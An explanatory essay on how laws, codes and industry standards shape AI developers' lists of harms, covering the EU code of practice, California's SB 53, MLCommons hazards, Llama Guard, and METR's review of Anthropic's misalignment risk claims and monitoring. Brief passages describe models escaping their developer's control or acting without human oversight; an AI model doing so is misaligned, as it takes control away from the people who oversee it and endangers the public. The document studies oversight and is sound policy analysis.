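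Torchio and Goodger welcomed the end of the optional tier and thought the duty to consider mental health could matter for chatbots that flatter their users. They still wanted discrimination added at the next review, due by 2027. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* calls the result a compromise but notes that the four specified risks barely mention fundamental rights. Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that lawmakers had secured important provisions on rights and developers had won important concessions.

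*AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports lawmakers' complaints that the drafters had removed public transparency measures at the last minute. The final text of the code also dropped earlier protections for whistleblowers. The experts themselves called existing legal protection limited and recommended that the Commission's AI Office open a dedicated channel for reports.

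### State laws in America

California put protection for whistleblowers into law. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

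- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

The thresholds in California's law are much lower than those in OpenAI's framework. A model that could help someone kill 100 people with a biological weapon would meet California's definition but not OpenAI's. But the law lists only three causes of harm, all narrow. If a chatbot encouraged 60 people to harm themselves over a year, the total would pass the law's threshold of 50, but these would be separate incidents and would fit none of the three causes.

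The state decides which catastrophic risks large developers must plan for. Developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess those risks, and must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They still choose the thresholds at which a model's capabilities count as dangerous.

The whistleblower rules cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or a suitable colleague that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and pass what they learn to their directors. These rules would help someone like the trust and safety worker who left his job because he feared having to become a whistleblower,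 but only if his concern was a catastrophic risk. An employee who tests for racial bias would have to rely on more general employment law.

Laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Until those audits begin in 2028, Illinois and other states will depend mainly on what companies report.

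### A shared list from MLCommons

MLCommons, the industry consortium, addressed harms that these laws mostly leave out. Its working group included people from companies, universities, policy organisations and civil society. In April 2024 the group published a list of 13 hazards, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, self-harm, hate, privacy, defamation and indiscriminate weapons, but its first benchmark had tests for only seven of them. The group could therefore list a hazard before it had a way to measure it, whereas the EU's drafters gave weight to whether anyone had already assessed a risk.

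Much less is public about how the group reached agreement than about the EU's negotiations. Outsiders can compare its published versions, but there are no leaked lobbying papers to show which members wanted a hazard added, narrowed or removed. Civil society members may have won important arguments, or companies may, early on, have dropped the hazards they disliked.

Meta built the working group's list of 13 hazards into Llama Guard 3, a model that checks what users write and what a chatbot replies. Meta added a fourteenth hazard for abuse of tools that run computer code. When Llama Guard classifies a text as unsafe, it also outputs the hazard category. Developers who use the model get the working group's categories, as Meta interprets them, without having to write a policy.

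A model can misapply its own definition of harm. Chance and Chang found that Llama Guard flagged reclaimed slurs, which its definition of hate appears to permit. They could identify the mismatch because the definition was public. WildGuard was trained on 13 narrower categories of its own, but its category for toxic language and hate has no definition, and its output shows only whether a text is harmful. An outsider who disagrees with a result can't tell which rule the text supposedly broke.

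CDT's joint letter cited the MLCommons list as proof that developers could identify hazards in practice. The list is weaker support for putting discrimination back into the EU code, because Llama Guard flags text that demeans people, and a biased recruitment model might only return a ranking that contains no such text.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

A law or standard can name a harm without anyone checking a company's claims about it. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, checked two of Anthropic's claims in autumn 2026. It used Anthropic's own harm categories, so it tested the company's conclusions but did not choose which harms to consider.

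Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against their developers' intentions. In an October review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section of Anthropic's risk report, METR said its best guess was that this claim was correct. But METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

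METR had also seen examples that do not appear in the public version, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is one of the best arguments for giving reviewers confidential access.

In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which used internal data from Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with research. It also said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. These findings make METR's October review less reassuring, because that review had agreed that risk was low chiefly because the models were limited, and METR now found that they were improving faster.

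Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but it leaves readers having to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. METR did publicly disclose the redactions and its disagreement with the company, which a reviewer beholden to the company would probably have avoided.

Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic stated that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR may have influenced the decision, but the announcement came in a filing for Anthropic's planned share sale, and companies also have legal reasons to be careful about what they tell investors in such filings.

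These reviews depended on Anthropic's cooperation. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report that developers usually give outside reviewers access through individual contracts that the public rarely sees. They add that developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until 2024 and now works for an organisation that promotes audits, and several of the other contributors work for METR. They have an interest in a larger role for auditors, but also direct experience of how companies limit that role.

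One proposal for auditing AI companies sets out four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice. At the second, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation, including how it makes safety decisions. Auditors can't yet reach the third or fourth level, and only the fourth would let them rule out serious deception by the company. The proposal covers addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm as well as misuse and security, so it is broader than California's definition of catastrophic risk.

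### Auditors by the end of December

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September.

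The timetable is a problem because the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for the controls are ready. A company could reasonably use that month to show its auditor how it works, but it could also choose an undemanding auditor who is already under contract when the standards arrive. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, as well as waiting periods for people who move between a company and its auditor.

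A commitment to have an internal safety team could make it harder for a company to close that team, since the government and the public could point to the promise. But the dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team showed that such a promise needs to define what counts as a team. Otherwise, a company could satisfy it with a few people who have the right title but can't delay a launch.

### More leverage, or a narrower view

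The interviews with ethics staff suggest that legal arguments can persuade reluctant executives. But the interviews took place before the EU code and the state laws, so they don't show that these categories have changed a launch.

The clearest documentary evidence that outside rules influence companies' harm categories concerns manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own list three months before the EU code included harmful manipulation. OpenAI's 2026 document on its legal duties covers harmful manipulation, very probably because of the law. Outsiders can't tell how much testing followed.

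Zhu found a similar effect on procedure. In its compliance framework, Anthropic promises to explain any material change within 30 days, in almost the same words as California's law. Anthropic has withdrawn the framework's three earlier versions, so readers can't check its description of what changed against the old texts. Neither California nor the EU requires a company to list every change, so a company can obey both sets of rules and still leave readers unaware that it has weakened a commitment.

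The argument that outside categories narrow attention also has support. METR wrote an example safety framework for an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the third draft of the EU code. The framework's list of known unacceptable risks begins with the same four. METR did not present the framework as ideal, but a company in a hurry could copy it and never consider discrimination. The earlier evidence from ethics staff and auditors, whose work tended to follow legal requirements, also supports the argument.

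Researchers can start with a legal list of harms and add to it. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a test of 33 systems that screen for harmful content, took three categories from the EU code and left out loss of control, which such systems can't detect. After reviewing other taxonomies, the researchers added eight categories, including self-harm, hate speech, privacy and harm to minors. Each of the 11 categories got 100 test requests, so the legal ones received no extra weight. But these researchers were independent and wanted broad coverage. A safety team with a deadline and a fixed budget has to decide which tests to run first, and will find it hard to put a voluntary test ahead of a legal duty.

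The evidence that outside harm categories give staff leverage is therefore better on whether a company keeps a named harm on its list, while the evidence that they narrow staff's attention is better on how staff spend their time. Both effects can occur in the same company. An employee who finds that a model can help with cyberattacks can now tell executives that the EU code requires them to assess the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. A colleague who finds that the model ranks job applicants by race can ask executives to consider the problem, but has to persuade them that it counts as a systemic risk.
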